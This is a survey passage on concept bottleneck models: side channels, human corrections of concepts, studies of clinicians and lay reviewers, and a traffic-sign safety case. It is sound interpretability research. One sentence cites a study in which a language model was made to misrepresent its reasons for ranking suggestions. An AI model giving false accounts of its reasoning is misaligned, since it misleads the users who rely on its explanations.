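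Havasi and colleagues proposed a different measure, the completeness score, which compares the information in the concepts with the information in the concepts and the input together:

τ = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X).

The completeness score is 0 for the lizard and the salamander with the original two concepts and 1 once "scales" is on the list. Debot and Marra point out that it doesn't measure what a model uses. If the concepts are complete but the label predictor puts all its weight on one unnamed unit that summarises them, the score is 1, although nobody can see from the weights how any concept affects the decision. The SIS would reveal this problem, because replacing that one unit would remove all the information the label predictor uses.

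The SIS counts only changed decisions, so it misses a side channel that moves a probability from 0.55 to 0.95. It also misses information that leaks through the concept scores, which is why Debot and Marra rounded the scores first. The result can depend on the replacement value too. If an unnamed unit normally lies between 40 and 60, setting it to 0 gives the label predictor an input unlike any in its training data, and some decisions may change for that reason alone.

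A developer whose model has a side channel could report its accuracy with the channel on and off, the share of decisions that change, the margin of error, and the value that replaces the channel's output when it is off. Separate figures for each class would help, because most decisions in one class could change even if only 12% change overall. The accuracy of a simple classifier given the true concepts would help the certifier estimate how much the concept list itself limits the model's accuracy.

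The software can also run this test on individual X-rays, computing both answers for each one and alerting the radiologist when they differ. She would then know that the ten scores on her screen don't account for this grade and that she should look at the image for whatever they leave out.

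## Correcting concepts by hand

Correcting a wrong bone spur score gives a radiologist finer control than overruling the model's final answer. This kind of correction, called an intervention, suits tasks where the concepts are easier to judge than the answer. For example, most people can see that a bird's wing is red without knowing the species. Researchers also use interventions to test models. If a model decides from its concepts, giving it the correct concept values should improve its decisions, and many papers cite this improvement as evidence about how the model works.

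### Intervention curves

Studies usually report an intervention curve, which plots the model's error against the number of corrected concepts. For their curves, Koh and colleagues simulated the expert with software that copied in the annotated values. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 grade points to about 0.3. For birds, they corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and skipped any body part that the photograph didn't show. They had to correct several groups to get a large gain, partly because they chose the groups at random. They call the bird results optimistic, since real experts make mistakes and birds of one species don't all look alike.

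How well a model responds to corrections depends on how it was trained. The independent knee model was slightly worse than the others before any correction and the best after all ten corrections, because its label predictor had learned from true concept values. A joint model with a very low weight on concept errors (λ = 0.01) got slightly worse when given the true concepts. A linear label predictor also responded less well to corrections than a small network did, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. They concluded that a model's accuracy on the concepts and the label is not enough to predict how well it will respond to corrections.

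Laguna and colleagues turn the idea into a single number, intervenability, which is the average drop in label error:

average of [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) − L_Y(f(c′), y)],

where c′ is the list of concepts after the edit. A positive value means that corrections help on average. It doesn't mean that every correction helps.

### Which concept to correct first

A radiologist who has time to check only two of ten concept scores has to choose which two. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of choosing. The simplest is to pick the score closest to 0.5, where the encoder is least certain. When classifying birds, this rule needed 12 corrections to halve the species error, while random choice needed 43. The gap was smaller when whole groups of concepts were corrected at once, with 7 groups needed under the rule and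 11 under random choice.

An uncertain score may hardly affect the decision, though. If "hardened bone" has a probability of 0.5 and a tiny weight, checking it wastes the radiologist's time. Another rule therefore estimates how much the prediction would change. For a concept with probability p, it computes

(1 − p) · D(prediction if absent ‖ current prediction) + p · D(prediction if present ‖ current prediction),

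where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. This rule did best on a set of skin images, although its lead over random choice was smaller than the uncertainty rule's lead on birds. It has to run the label predictor 2k + 2 times for k concepts, or 226 times for 112, which normally costs far less than a minute of an expert's time.

Neither rule is good at finding confident mistakes. An encoder that infers a hidden tail's colour from the head may give that colour a score of 0.98, and the reviewer will check other concepts instead. Shin and colleagues got excellent results by starting with the concepts whose scores were furthest from their true values, but that rule requires knowing the true values already.

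Correcting one concept can also correct others. The extra module in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* uses its record of how concepts vary together to update the scores that the person didn't change. On birds, this raised the area under the accuracy curve, which can't exceed 1, from 0.955 to 0.968. Suppose the radiologist raises the spur logit from −1 to 3, and the module moves the narrowing logit 0.6 times as far. The narrowing logit then rises by 2.4, say from −0.5 to 1.9, and the probability of narrowing goes from 0.38 to 0.87. But if this patient has spurs and a joint of normal width, the radiologist's correct edit has created a new error, and she will notice it only if the display shows which other scores changed.

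### When a true correction does harm

Take a model with two hard concepts, no leakage and no side channel. Concept a counts towards a diagnosis and concept b counts against it. The model gives a positive result whenever

1 + 3a − 3b > 0.

The patient has both signs, and the encoder misses both.

| What the label predictor receives | a | b | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder's prediction | 0 | 0 | 1 | Positive (right) |
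| b corrected | 0 | 1 | −2 | Negative (wrong) |
| a corrected | 1 | 0 | 4 | Positive (right) |
| Both corrected | 1 | 1 | 1 | Positive (right) |

The two mistakes cancel out, so the original decision is right. If a doctor notices only the mistake in b and corrects it, the diagnosis becomes wrong, because a is still incorrectly shown as absent and nothing offsets that error. The explanation is nevertheless faithful at every stage, since the displayed values are exactly the ones the label predictor used.

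This can happen in any weighted sum. Correcting concept i changes the score by wᵢ times the size of the encoder's error. If two errors pushed the score in opposite directions, correcting only one leaves nothing to offset the other. If a correction reverses a decision, the doctor should therefore check the other concepts with large weights before accepting the new answer. A model that updates related concepts after a correction might also avoid the harm here, if a and b usually occur together.

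True information also spoils many decisions in practice. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes moderately raising the scores of concepts labelled as present in each picture. Accuracy on birds rose from 76.5% to 83.2%. The edits fixed 60.7% of the wrong predictions (roughly 830) but spoiled 9.9% of the right ones (roughly 440). Cancelling errors may explain only some of the spoiled predictions, because the edits left wrongly high scores alone.

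### Harm through a side channel

Verghese and colleagues define harm as an average over many cases. If R(S) is the average label error after someone corrects the set of concepts S, the harm is

η(S) = R(S) − R(no corrections).

They call it endpoint harm if S contains every named concept, and partial harm if S contains only some. Partial harm matters more to a reviewer, who will rarely check all 50 or 100 concepts on a list.

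They then prove that the two conditions for benign leakage, localisation and sufficiency, don't prevent harm. Their proof uses a label made of a named concept C and a missing concept U, each decided by a fair coin. With one choice of numbers, the label is

Y = C + 10 · U.

The encoder gets C wrong 1% of the time. The side channel carries a value Z that is 0 if U equals the encoder's score for C and 1 if they differ. The label predictor recovers U from Z and the score, even when the score is wrong.

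Suppose C is 1 and U is 0, so the label is 1, but the encoder gives C a score of 0. Z is then 0, and the predictor correctly recovers U = 0 and outputs 0, which is off by 1. If a person corrects C to 1, Z stays at 0 and no longer matches the score. The predictor then computes U as 1 and outputs 11, which is off by 10. Averaged over all cases, such corrections raise the squared error from 0.01 to 1.

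Localisation holds exactly in this example, and sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits. Making the encoder's errors rarer makes that gap arbitrarily small, and replacing 10 with a larger number makes the harm arbitrarily large. The theorem therefore shows that the two conditions do not make corrections safe. However, the harm can grow without limit only because the label can, and the model gives a wrong answer in 1% of cases both before and after the correction.

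The example also shows why a person can't edit one part of a hybrid model in isolation. The label predictor learned to interpret the side channel together with the encoder's scores, including the wrong ones, so changing a score can change what the rest of the layer means.

### Partial corrections on bird photographs

Verghese and colleagues tested how often this happens on CUB. They drew up 80 lists of 50 concepts, incomplete to different degrees, and trained three hybrid models on each list. The models had 32 unnamed values and used concept labels for individual photographs instead of one set per species. For each model, they corrected the concepts in the same 512 random orders and measured the average error after every step.

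The first version had no special training for corrections, and correcting all 50 concepts made its predictions slightly worse. The second version added L_int, Espinosa Zarlenga's training term for fully corrected concepts, and correcting all 50 then helped slightly. But on 91.2% of the paths, at least one intermediate state was worse than no correction.

The third version added a monotonic loss, which penalises harmful steps. During training, the software picks a random set S of concepts to correct and one further concept i. If ℓ(S) is the label error on a picture after correcting S, the loss is

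L_mono = average of max(0, ℓ(S with i) − ℓ(S)).

When a step makes things worse, the penalty equals the size of the harm; otherwise it is zero. The researchers let this penalty change only the unnamed values and the label predictor, not the concept scores, so that training couldn't hide the problem by distorting the scores.

With this loss, the share of paths with a harmful state fell to 51.4%. Accuracy without corrections was about 78% for all three versions.

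These percentages overstate the problem. Verghese and colleagues counted a path as harmful if the average error rose by more than 0.00000001 at any intermediate step. They measured error as log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right species. The worst partial harm they found in each model averaged 0.0054 for the second version and 0.0004 for the third. A harm of 0.0054 is equivalent to the probability of the right species falling from 0.700 to 0.696. Even the endpoint harm in the first version, 0.0198, is equivalent to a fall from 0.700 to 0.686.

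There are two reasons not to dismiss the harms. First, the harms are averages over 2,374 test photographs, so a step that barely changes the average could still reverse the decision for a few birds. Second, the 512 orders pass through at most about 25,000 of the roughly 10¹⁵ possible intermediate states, so worse states may exist. In a smaller simulation with five concepts, where the researchers could check every state, 84% of paths were harmful without either training term.

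Harm was greater when the concept list left more of the species unexplained. This gives developers another reason to look for missing concepts before they rely on a side channel.

Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that the monotonic loss has limits. It trains the model on corrections in random order, whereas reviewers start with whatever looks wrong or uncertain. Some of the random combinations are implausible, and random sampling can miss important ones. The loss may also discourage correct reasoning. In the example with a and b, correcting b alone hurts because b rightly counts against the diagnosis. If training can't change the scores and there is no side channel to adjust, the obvious way to reduce the penalty is to give b less weight, which would make the model worse for patients in whom b matters. A certifier should therefore want the harm to be small and rare, but not necessarily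 zero.

### Corrections on degraded pictures

A person's help would be most valuable on pictures unlike those in the training data, such as a noisy X-ray that a radiologist can still read. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues tested this in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) by scattering black and white pixels over the test pictures.

An ordinary CBM was as accurate on noisy pictures as on clean ones once every concept had been corrected. Concept embedding models didn't recover, although they had been much more accurate than the CBM on clean pictures when a quarter of the bird concepts were available (74.4% against 56.5%).

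The difference arises because a correction in an ordinary CBM replaces the network's prediction with a constant, such as 1 for "present". Once every concept has been corrected, nothing from the noisy picture reaches the label predictor. In a concept embedding model, the person only chooses between two lists of numbers that the network has computed from the picture, so noise can distort the one she chooses. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

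They propose a minimum standard for any such model, called bounded intervenability. After a person corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that uses only those concepts. Otherwise, the doctor could get more accurate predictions from a classifier that uses only her findings and not the X-ray.

Their own design, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed list of numbers and adds a second list computed from the picture. It multiplies the second list by

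1 − H(p),

where H(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of the concept's predicted probability. At p = 0.5 the factor is 0 and the picture adds nothing. At p = 0.99 it is 0.92. The idea is that noisy pictures usually make the encoder less certain, which closes the side channel when it is least reliable.

MixCEM mostly met the standard on noisy pictures, with exceptions on CIFAR-10 and briefly on celebrity faces. Corrections didn't always restore the accuracy it had on clean pictures, and they can't help if the noise also keeps the person from recognising the concept. Without corrections, noise in 5% of the pixels cut its accuracy on the incomplete bird task from 74.5% to 29.7%, compared with 24.1% for the concept embedding model. The method also depends on the encoder being uncertain when it is wrong, and some changes, like an unfamiliar background, may leave it confident.

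### Experts who make mistakes

Most intervention curves are calculated as if the person were always right. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) drops this assumption in an artificial robot classification task. A CBM on its own was 84.5% accurate. The benchmark then let different sources correct the concepts the model was uncertain about.

| Source of corrections | At most one concept | At most three | All uncertain concepts |
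|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Expert | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

The expert's first correction helped, but further ones undid part of the gain. The language model's corrections made the CBM slightly worse than it was with no corrections.

More corrections can hurt, perhaps because the person making them errs more often than the encoder. An encoder with a 3% error rate gets about 3.4 of 112 bird concepts wrong, while a careful person who re-enters all 112 with a 5% error rate gets 5.6 wrong. Her corrections help only on concepts where she is more reliable than the encoder. Shin and colleagues found that even a single wrong concept was associated with a 25% increase in species error.

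Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore train the model to decide, for each concept and for the final label, whether to answer or defer to a person. A wrong answer adds 1 to the loss, and a deferral adds λ, plus another 1 if the person is wrong. (This λ is the penalty for deferring and is unrelated to the weight on concept errors.) If λ is 0.05 and the person is wrong 10% of the time, deferring adds 0.15 on average, so the model should defer only when its own chance of error is above 15%.

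An experiment on the CUB bird dataset simulated fallible experts using the uncertainty that the dataset's annotators had recorded. The model did no better when it could ask these experts about concepts than when it could ask only about the species. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 94.9%. When the penalty for asking was low, the system reached nearly 100% accuracy on species, but only because it sent almost every bird to a simulated expert who never got the species wrong.

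In one example from Pugnana and colleagues, the model referred five of the 112 concepts for a photograph of a sparrow to an expert. With the answers, it identified the species correctly, which it would not have done otherwise. But the questions covered underparts partly hidden by grass and a back that was barely visible, so a real reviewer would have had to guess or say that she couldn't tell. Pugnana and colleagues also assume a single expert and apply the same penalty to a question about a wing as to one about the species.

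### What a successful test shows

A steady rise in accuracy does not establish as much as *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) claims. The paper says the smooth curve demonstrates that the models "truly leverage accurate concept information".

The rise does show that the label predictor responds to the named scores, and that it usually gives better answers when those scores are true. A failed test can also expose a fault. The knee model that got worse when given the true concept values had learned scores that no longer matched their names.

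But a correction replaces the encoder's score, which is what the reviewer wants to know about. Suppose again that the encoder raises the spur score for X-rays from one hospital. Overwriting the score with the true value removes the hospital's influence, and the grade improves. The curve looks excellent, while every uncorrected grade still depends partly on the hospital. In a strict CBM, the last point on the curve, accuracy after full correction, would be the same if developers replaced the encoder with a random number generator.

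The bird dataset usually used for this test makes it even easier. All images of a species share the same concept labels, so a person who replaces enough of the model's predicted concepts with those labels practically gives the model the species.

A good response to concept edits doesn't prove that a model has a bottleneck, since Laguna and colleagues trained ordinary networks to respond well to them. Results that barely improve with corrections are just as ambiguous. Almudévar and colleagues found that corrections changed little on MPI3D and Shapes3D, where the concepts predict the label only weakly, so even a model that relied on them entirely would have gained little.

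Better controls make the test more informative. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) adds deliberately wrong corrections. A model that bypasses its concepts should gain little from true values and lose little from false ones. The paper calls the result responsiveness and warns against treating it as a direct measure of leakage. As a control, *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* raises the same number of scores per picture but shuffles which score belongs to which concept. If the shuffled edits helped as much as the real ones, the gain would not depend on the concept names.

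The noise experiment suggests a sharper check for side channels. A certifier can take a clean picture and a noisy copy, set every named concept to its true value in both, and compare the outputs. In a strict bottleneck, the outputs must be identical. If they differ, information from the picture has reached the label predictor without passing through the named concepts.

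## What human reviewers gain from concept explanations

To learn how concepts help reviewers, researchers have to compare people's decisions with and without the concepts on the screen. Simulated corrections can't show this, because real reviewers get tired, overlook details and may never use the controls.

Bogani and colleagues did this in two online experiments with 705 participants in total. Each participant classified ten items with one of four kinds of support:

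- none;
- the model's label only;
- the label and six concepts, shown as blue or grey boxes;
- the label and six boxes that the participant could click, which changed the concept and updated the label.

The model was right on eight of the ten items. Participants never learned whether their own answers were correct, but the five most accurate people in each group won £5.

In the first experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. Most people know this task, but the concepts were vague, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone". Two of the researchers annotated the emails independently and agreed on only 74% of the concept values. In the second, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow, Le Conte's and Savannah. The birds were less familiar, but concepts like "striped chest" were easier to check, and the two annotators agreed on 90%. The researchers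 used only photographs that clearly showed every relevant part of the bird, which made the concepts more useful than they would be on typical photographs.

| Support | All emails | All birds | Birds the model got right | Birds the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
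| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The three approximate figures follow from the two columns to their left, and rounding could put them off by four or five points.

With emails, participants did better with any kind of support than with none, and the three supported groups didn't differ significantly, so the label alone accounts for most of the gain. On the emails that the model got wrong, people with fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people with only the label. This is the best result for concepts in either experiment, though it only just reached significance. But people without any support did about as well on those emails as people with concepts. The concepts therefore seem to have protected participants from a misleading label, which is useful to a reviewer who will see the label anyway.

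With birds, both concept groups did significantly better than people without support, while the label-only group did not. But neither concept group did significantly better than the label-only group, so these results don't show that the concepts caused the improvement.

The last two columns suggest where the fixed concepts' small lead over the label came from. People with concepts did better when the model was right and slightly worse when it was wrong:

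0.8 · 90% + 0.2 · 50% = 82%, compared with 0.8 · 85% + 0.2 · 55% = 79%.

If the model had been right only half the time, both groups would have scored 70%. These differences could be due to chance, but the calculation shows that a group can become more accurate simply by agreeing with a good model more often.

The results for wrong labels are the least certain. Each group gave only about 170 to 190 such answers, covering at most six emails and four birds, so a difference of less than ten points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

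### Who edits the concepts

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did so (36% with emails and 35% with birds). Overall, participants edited wrong concepts more often than right ones, as the designers of CBMs hope, but they left most of the wrong ones unchanged. With emails they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones, and with birds 33% and 5%.

On emails, accuracy was 82% with an edit and 83% without, which was not a significant difference. On birds, accuracy was 88% with an edit and 79% without. When Bogani and colleagues excluded the people who never edited, the editable group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049).

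That comparison is vulnerable to self-selection. People who click on the boxes may also look harder at the bird, while the label-only group still included its least careful members. The excluded people must have averaged about 77%, slightly less than people who saw only the label. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that it explains the whole gain, because the same exclusion didn't lead to a comparable gain with emails. This is only a partial answer, since extra effort may help more with visible stripes than with the tone of an email. An experiment could avoid the problem by requiring everyone in one group to confirm or change each concept before answering.

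### Confidence and trust

No type of support changed people's confidence in their answers about emails. For answers about birds, people who could edit concepts were more confident than people without support (medians of 4 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 6).

Trust did not differ significantly among the supported groups on an eight-item questionnaire. When people who never edited concepts were excluded, one item differed in both experiments. Editors agreed less than the label-only group that the system could do the task better than a novice. On a seven-point scale, the editors' median was 3.5 for emails and 4 for birds, compared with 4 and 5 for the label-only group. Editors had seen the model's mistakes in detail, so their lower opinion of it may have been more accurate.

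Visible mistakes can also make people reject a correct answer. In an exploratory analysis of birds that the model had classified correctly, each additional wrong concept multiplied the odds that a person answered correctly by 0.72 if people couldn't edit the concepts, and by 1.21 if they could. The two effects differed significantly, but neither was significant by itself. If the pattern is real, editing may reassure a reviewer that a mistaken concept didn't change the answer.

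Questionnaires are much less informative than watching what people do. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of explanations from language models, notes that the trust people report may differ from how much they rely on a system, and that explanations often make a system seem more reliable even when they are incorrect.

### Blackjack players and dermatologists

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with advice from either a more accurate or a less accurate CBM. The concepts were facts about the cards, such as the total value of the player's hand. Adding concepts to the advice raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with the more accurate model, and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the less accurate one. The combined effect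 had a p-value of 0.042 in a one-sided test for improvement. A two-sided test, which also allows for harm, would have given about 0.08, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

Being able to edit concepts didn't significantly improve people's moves. People agreed with the model in 86.7% of the games in which they edited concepts and 77.1% of the others. Furby and colleagues see a risk of over-trust in this difference. However, they counted agreement with any advice the model gave before, during or after the edits, so each edit gave people another chance to agree. Counting only the final advice lowers the 86.7% to 83.3%.

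Twelve doctors with experience in dermatology also diagnosed ten pictures of skin, each showing either melanoma or a harmless growth. The model used 22 concepts and was right on seven of the ten pictures. Doctors who edited concepts were right 78.6% of the time, and those who didn't were right 78.0%. Every doctor had the concepts and the sliders for editing them, so the study can't show whether doctors did better with either than they would have with only the model's diagnosis or no assistance.

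The doctors agreed with the model on 82% of the cases they left unedited. Furby and colleagues read this as over-trust because the model was only 70% accurate. In the cases the doctors edited, they had agreed with the model's first answer 66% of the time, which Furby and colleagues take as a sign that editing helped the doctors calibrate their trust. A simpler explanation is that the doctors edited the cases where they already disagreed with the model. They may also have agreed with it on easy pictures without relying on it.

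The edits mostly made the concepts more accurate, but usually left the model's diagnoses no better or made them worse. Only 14 of the 93 edits changed the model's answer. Furby and colleagues suspect that doctors and the model rely on different concepts. Correcting only some of the errors can also do harm, and nearly half of the edits looked more like experiments than corrections. Simulated experts, by contrast, usually produce steady improvement.

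### How many concepts people can use

A display can also defeat its purpose by showing too much. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested this with 125 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Three groups looked at pictures of places, such as bedrooms, and marked which concepts they saw from a list of 8, 16 or 32. Software then scored four possible classes using weighted sums of the marks, fitted to imitate an ordinary network. A fourth group saw example pictures instead of concepts.

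| Explanation | Visible concepts recognised | Median time per picture | Model's answer predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| 10 example pictures | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often a participant's marks gave the highest score to the class the model had chosen. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only pictures for which the correct concepts would have led to that class, so perfect marking would have given 100%. Participants fell about 36 points short entirely because they misjudged the concepts.

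This is a bad sign for manual correction, because people who miss more than a quarter of the visible concepts would introduce errors of their own. A radiologist assessing knees should do better than crowd workers did with a list that could include items such as a sconce, but a longer list may well affect her in the same way.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a maximum of 32 concepts. They base this limit mainly on participants' preferences, as 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. Participants were already worse at recognising concepts with 16 than with 8, so the limit doesn't show that people use 32 well. At the pace of the 32-concept group, checking all 112 bird concepts would take about two minutes and 40 seconds per photograph. Bogani and colleagues used six concepts partly for this reason.

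### Studies with clinicians

Among specialists, the largest gain is in skin cancer diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) found that explanations based on the features dermatologists look for increased clinicians' trust and confidence. Both were self-reported, so a follow-up study measured diagnoses and tracked eye movements.

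That follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), reports a study in which 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 pictures of melanomas and harmless moles. They first saw only the AI's diagnosis, then diagnosed the same pictures again with an explanation added. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on melanomas and on moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The dermatologists also fixed their eyes on more points when they disagreed with the AI, which may indicate greater mental effort.

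The improvement was statistically significant, but the explanations always came second, so some of it could have come from looking at the pictures again. Giving half of the dermatologists the explanations first would have separated the two effects. The researchers had also added an output layer to an earlier concept bottleneck because its diagnoses didn't generalise well. The listed features fully account for a diagnosis only if that layer uses only the concept scores.

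Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Several studies linked explanations based on concepts or examples to better decisions as well as better opinions of the system, while methods such as saliency maps were more often linked only to better opinions. But Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence "methodologically fragile", and they rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. Furby and colleagues' study had 12 doctors, so it could be rated as having a moderate risk of bias at best.

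The participants in these experiments were all lay people or clinicians, not certifiers. A study of certifiers could give them several models, some with a hidden fault, and record which ones they approved. Their accuracy at classifying individual birds or moles would be weak evidence of which models they would approve.

### Better decisions without better understanding

Jacovi and Goldberg warned that better decisions are not evidence of a faithful explanation, and the sparrow experiment illustrates this. Bogani and colleagues had renamed some concepts to make them easier to interpret. The detector shown to participants as "crested head" had been trained on annotations of brown crowns, which describe colour rather than shape, and the one shown as "warm-coloured eyebrow" on annotations of the nape, the back of the neck. The boxes also showed rounded concept values while the label predictor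 used unrounded ones, so the researchers warned participants in the instructions that the same boxes could appear with different labels.

The instructions for the concept groups listed all six features and explained which species each one suggested. The other participants saw only three example photographs of each species. A person with the list could therefore have used it as a field guide, checking for features such as stripes on the chest, and become better at identifying sparrows without learning anything about the model. To rule this out, the study would need another group that saw the same list and the model's label, but not which features the model had detected.

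A convincing explanation can also make reviewers rely more on wrong answers, a risk the AI Act expects human overseers to watch for. Studies should report reviewers' accuracy separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong. This would reveal over-reliance, but not whether the explanation was faithful to the model.

Even experts can't always tell from a display which explanation is right. *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* compared two explanation methods on a network that classifies pictures of the digestive tract as normal or abnormal. Results from one method suggested that the network associates a visible medical instrument with "normal", while results from the other indicated that the instrument didn't matter. To find out which was right, the researchers pasted instruments into pictures that had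 none. Accuracy on abnormal pictures fell from 94.3% to 78.3%, while accuracy on normal ones rose slightly, so the instrument did push the network towards "normal".

### Separating faithful from plausible

An experiment could separate the two by giving people equally plausible displays from models that work differently. Suppose model A grades knees using two concepts, spurs and narrowing. Model B displays the same concepts but grades knees using a hospital's marker in the corner of the X-ray. The researchers first choose X-rays on which the marker and the concepts suggest the same grade, so that both models give identical answers. Each participant sees the display from only one model. The explanations must be equally plausible because the displays are identical.

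At this stage, participants have no way to tell which model they have. The researchers then introduce X-rays on which the marker and the concepts disagree. Participants see each X-ray with its concepts, predict the model's grade, and say how confident they are. The displayed concepts help people predict model A's grades but mislead them about model B's. If people remain just as confident with model B, the display has given them a false sense of understanding. Participants then see the model's grade and decide whether to accept it. Their decisions show how many unexpected grades it takes before they stop relying on the explanation.

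A third group could use model B with a display that names the marker, which would be a faithful but medically absurd explanation. If these participants rejected model B while those shown the medical concepts approved it, the plausible explanation would have hidden the fault. The researchers could also let certifiers ask for more test images before deciding, and check whether a convincing display made them ask for fewer.

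Nobody appears to have run this experiment with concept bottlenecks. Several studies have run similar experiments with other explanations, but most change plausibility and faithfulness together. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared explanations that reflected a classifier's statistics with random ones. When the classifier was moderately accurate, people trusted it most with explanations that reflected its statistics and least with random ones. But random explanations also look implausible, so people may have reacted only to that.

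*Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) had a language model deliberately misrepresent its reasons for ranking suggestions, and people reported trusting it less. This suggests people may sometimes notice unfaithful explanations. However, the invented reasons may have been less convincing than the model's ordinary ones, which the study assumed were faithful.

People can also be tolerant of bad explanations. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), participants guessed people's ages from photographs with help from a model and its saliency maps. Most called the maps reasonable, even those that obviously didn't focus on faces. On a seven-point scale, participants rated good maps 5.37 and random ones 4.71. Faulty maps didn't significantly reduce how closely people followed the model, though the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a sizeable effect.

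The closest match is *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), which varied the two properties independently. Participants decided whether to recommend or reject imaginary models, all supposedly 97% accurate. The researchers drew saliency maps by hand that highlighted either sensible or irrelevant parts of an image, and gave each map a very high or very low faithfulness score. Lay people's trust tended to follow the faithfulness score, while domain experts' trust tended to depend on whether the map agreed with what they knew.

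The result is troubling for concept bottlenecks, whose concepts usually come from the experts' own vocabulary. A radiologist might trust "bone spurs" because it is the reason she would have given, even when warned that the model may not have used it. But participants could read the score, so the experiment doesn't show whether either group would recognise an unfaithful explanation without it.

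## A safety case for a traffic sign classifier

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu et al., 2024) describes how a concept bottleneck could support one. Its example is a driving function for construction zones on highways. When the function's classifier identifies a roadwork sign, the car prompts the driver to take over, so a missed sign could leave the car driving itself into a construction zone.

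To their knowledge, nobody had used concept-based models in safety arguments before, though some earlier work comes close. *Providing Error Detection for Deep Learning Image Classifiers Using Self-Explainability* (2022) used concept explanations to detect errors in a classifier for the same 43 kinds of traffic sign. Feifel (2025), in *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, lists two of his papers from 2021, one on concept-based pedestrian detection and one on what interpretability contributes to its safety.

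### The semantic gap

A car should recognise roadwork signs, but it is hard to define exactly what counts as one. Developers usually write down only the name of the class and rely on the training pictures to define the rest. Engineers call the difference between what people intend and what they specify the semantic gap. For example, everyone on a project may intend the classifier to recognise the sign by its picture of a construction site, but a specification that gives only the class name also allows it to use the traffic cones behind the sign.

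Costa de Araujo and colleagues narrow the gap by describing every sign using 43 concepts (the match with the 43 classes is a coincidence). A roadwork sign, for example, has a white main colour, a red border, a triangular shape and a construction site symbol. *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models* (Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues, 2024) lists 43 concepts in the same five groups: four main colours, two border colours, four shapes, eight digits and 25 symbols.

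### The argument as a diagram

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing a safety argument as a tree. *The missing link* (2021) uses GSN for a perception component and explains the notation's parts. Goals are claims, strategies show how a claim breaks down into smaller ones, and solutions are the evidence at the bottom. Other nodes record context and assumptions. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes this diagram from the full safety case, which also includes the documents behind the evidence.

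Costa de Araujo and colleagues take the top of their tree from a general argument by Burton and Herd. The highest goal is that the learned system satisfies its safety requirements in the defined context. Five goals support it, covering the specification, the data, the model's design, its test results and its behaviour in operation. Costa de Araujo and colleagues argue that a concept bottleneck helps with every supporting goal except the one on data.

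### From one requirement to six

The starting requirement is "Roadwork signs shall be detected". For an ordinary network, this becomes a minimum recall (the share of real roadwork signs that the model finds) and a minimum precision (the share of its "roadwork" answers that are right). For a network with a concept layer, Costa de Araujo and colleagues also require the encoder to reach a minimum recall, on pictures of roadwork signs, for each of four concepts: white, the red border, the triangle and the construction symbol. They do not specify the thresholds.

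The extra requirements make a failed test more informative, because it shows which concept the encoder missed. They also allow some arithmetic of the kind that *The missing link* recommends, where each claim is a bound on a probability. If the encoder finds each of the four concepts in 99% of roadwork signs, it finds all four in at least

1 − 4 · 0.01 = 96%

of them. A developer who needs all four in 99% of the signs can therefore allow an average of only 0.25% misses per concept.

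Recall alone is too easy to satisfy, though, because the tests use only roadwork signs, which all have the four concepts. An encoder that output "white" for every image would pass the requirement for white. A certifier should therefore insist on precision too, and Costa de Araujo and colleagues note that developers can apply every class requirement to concepts.

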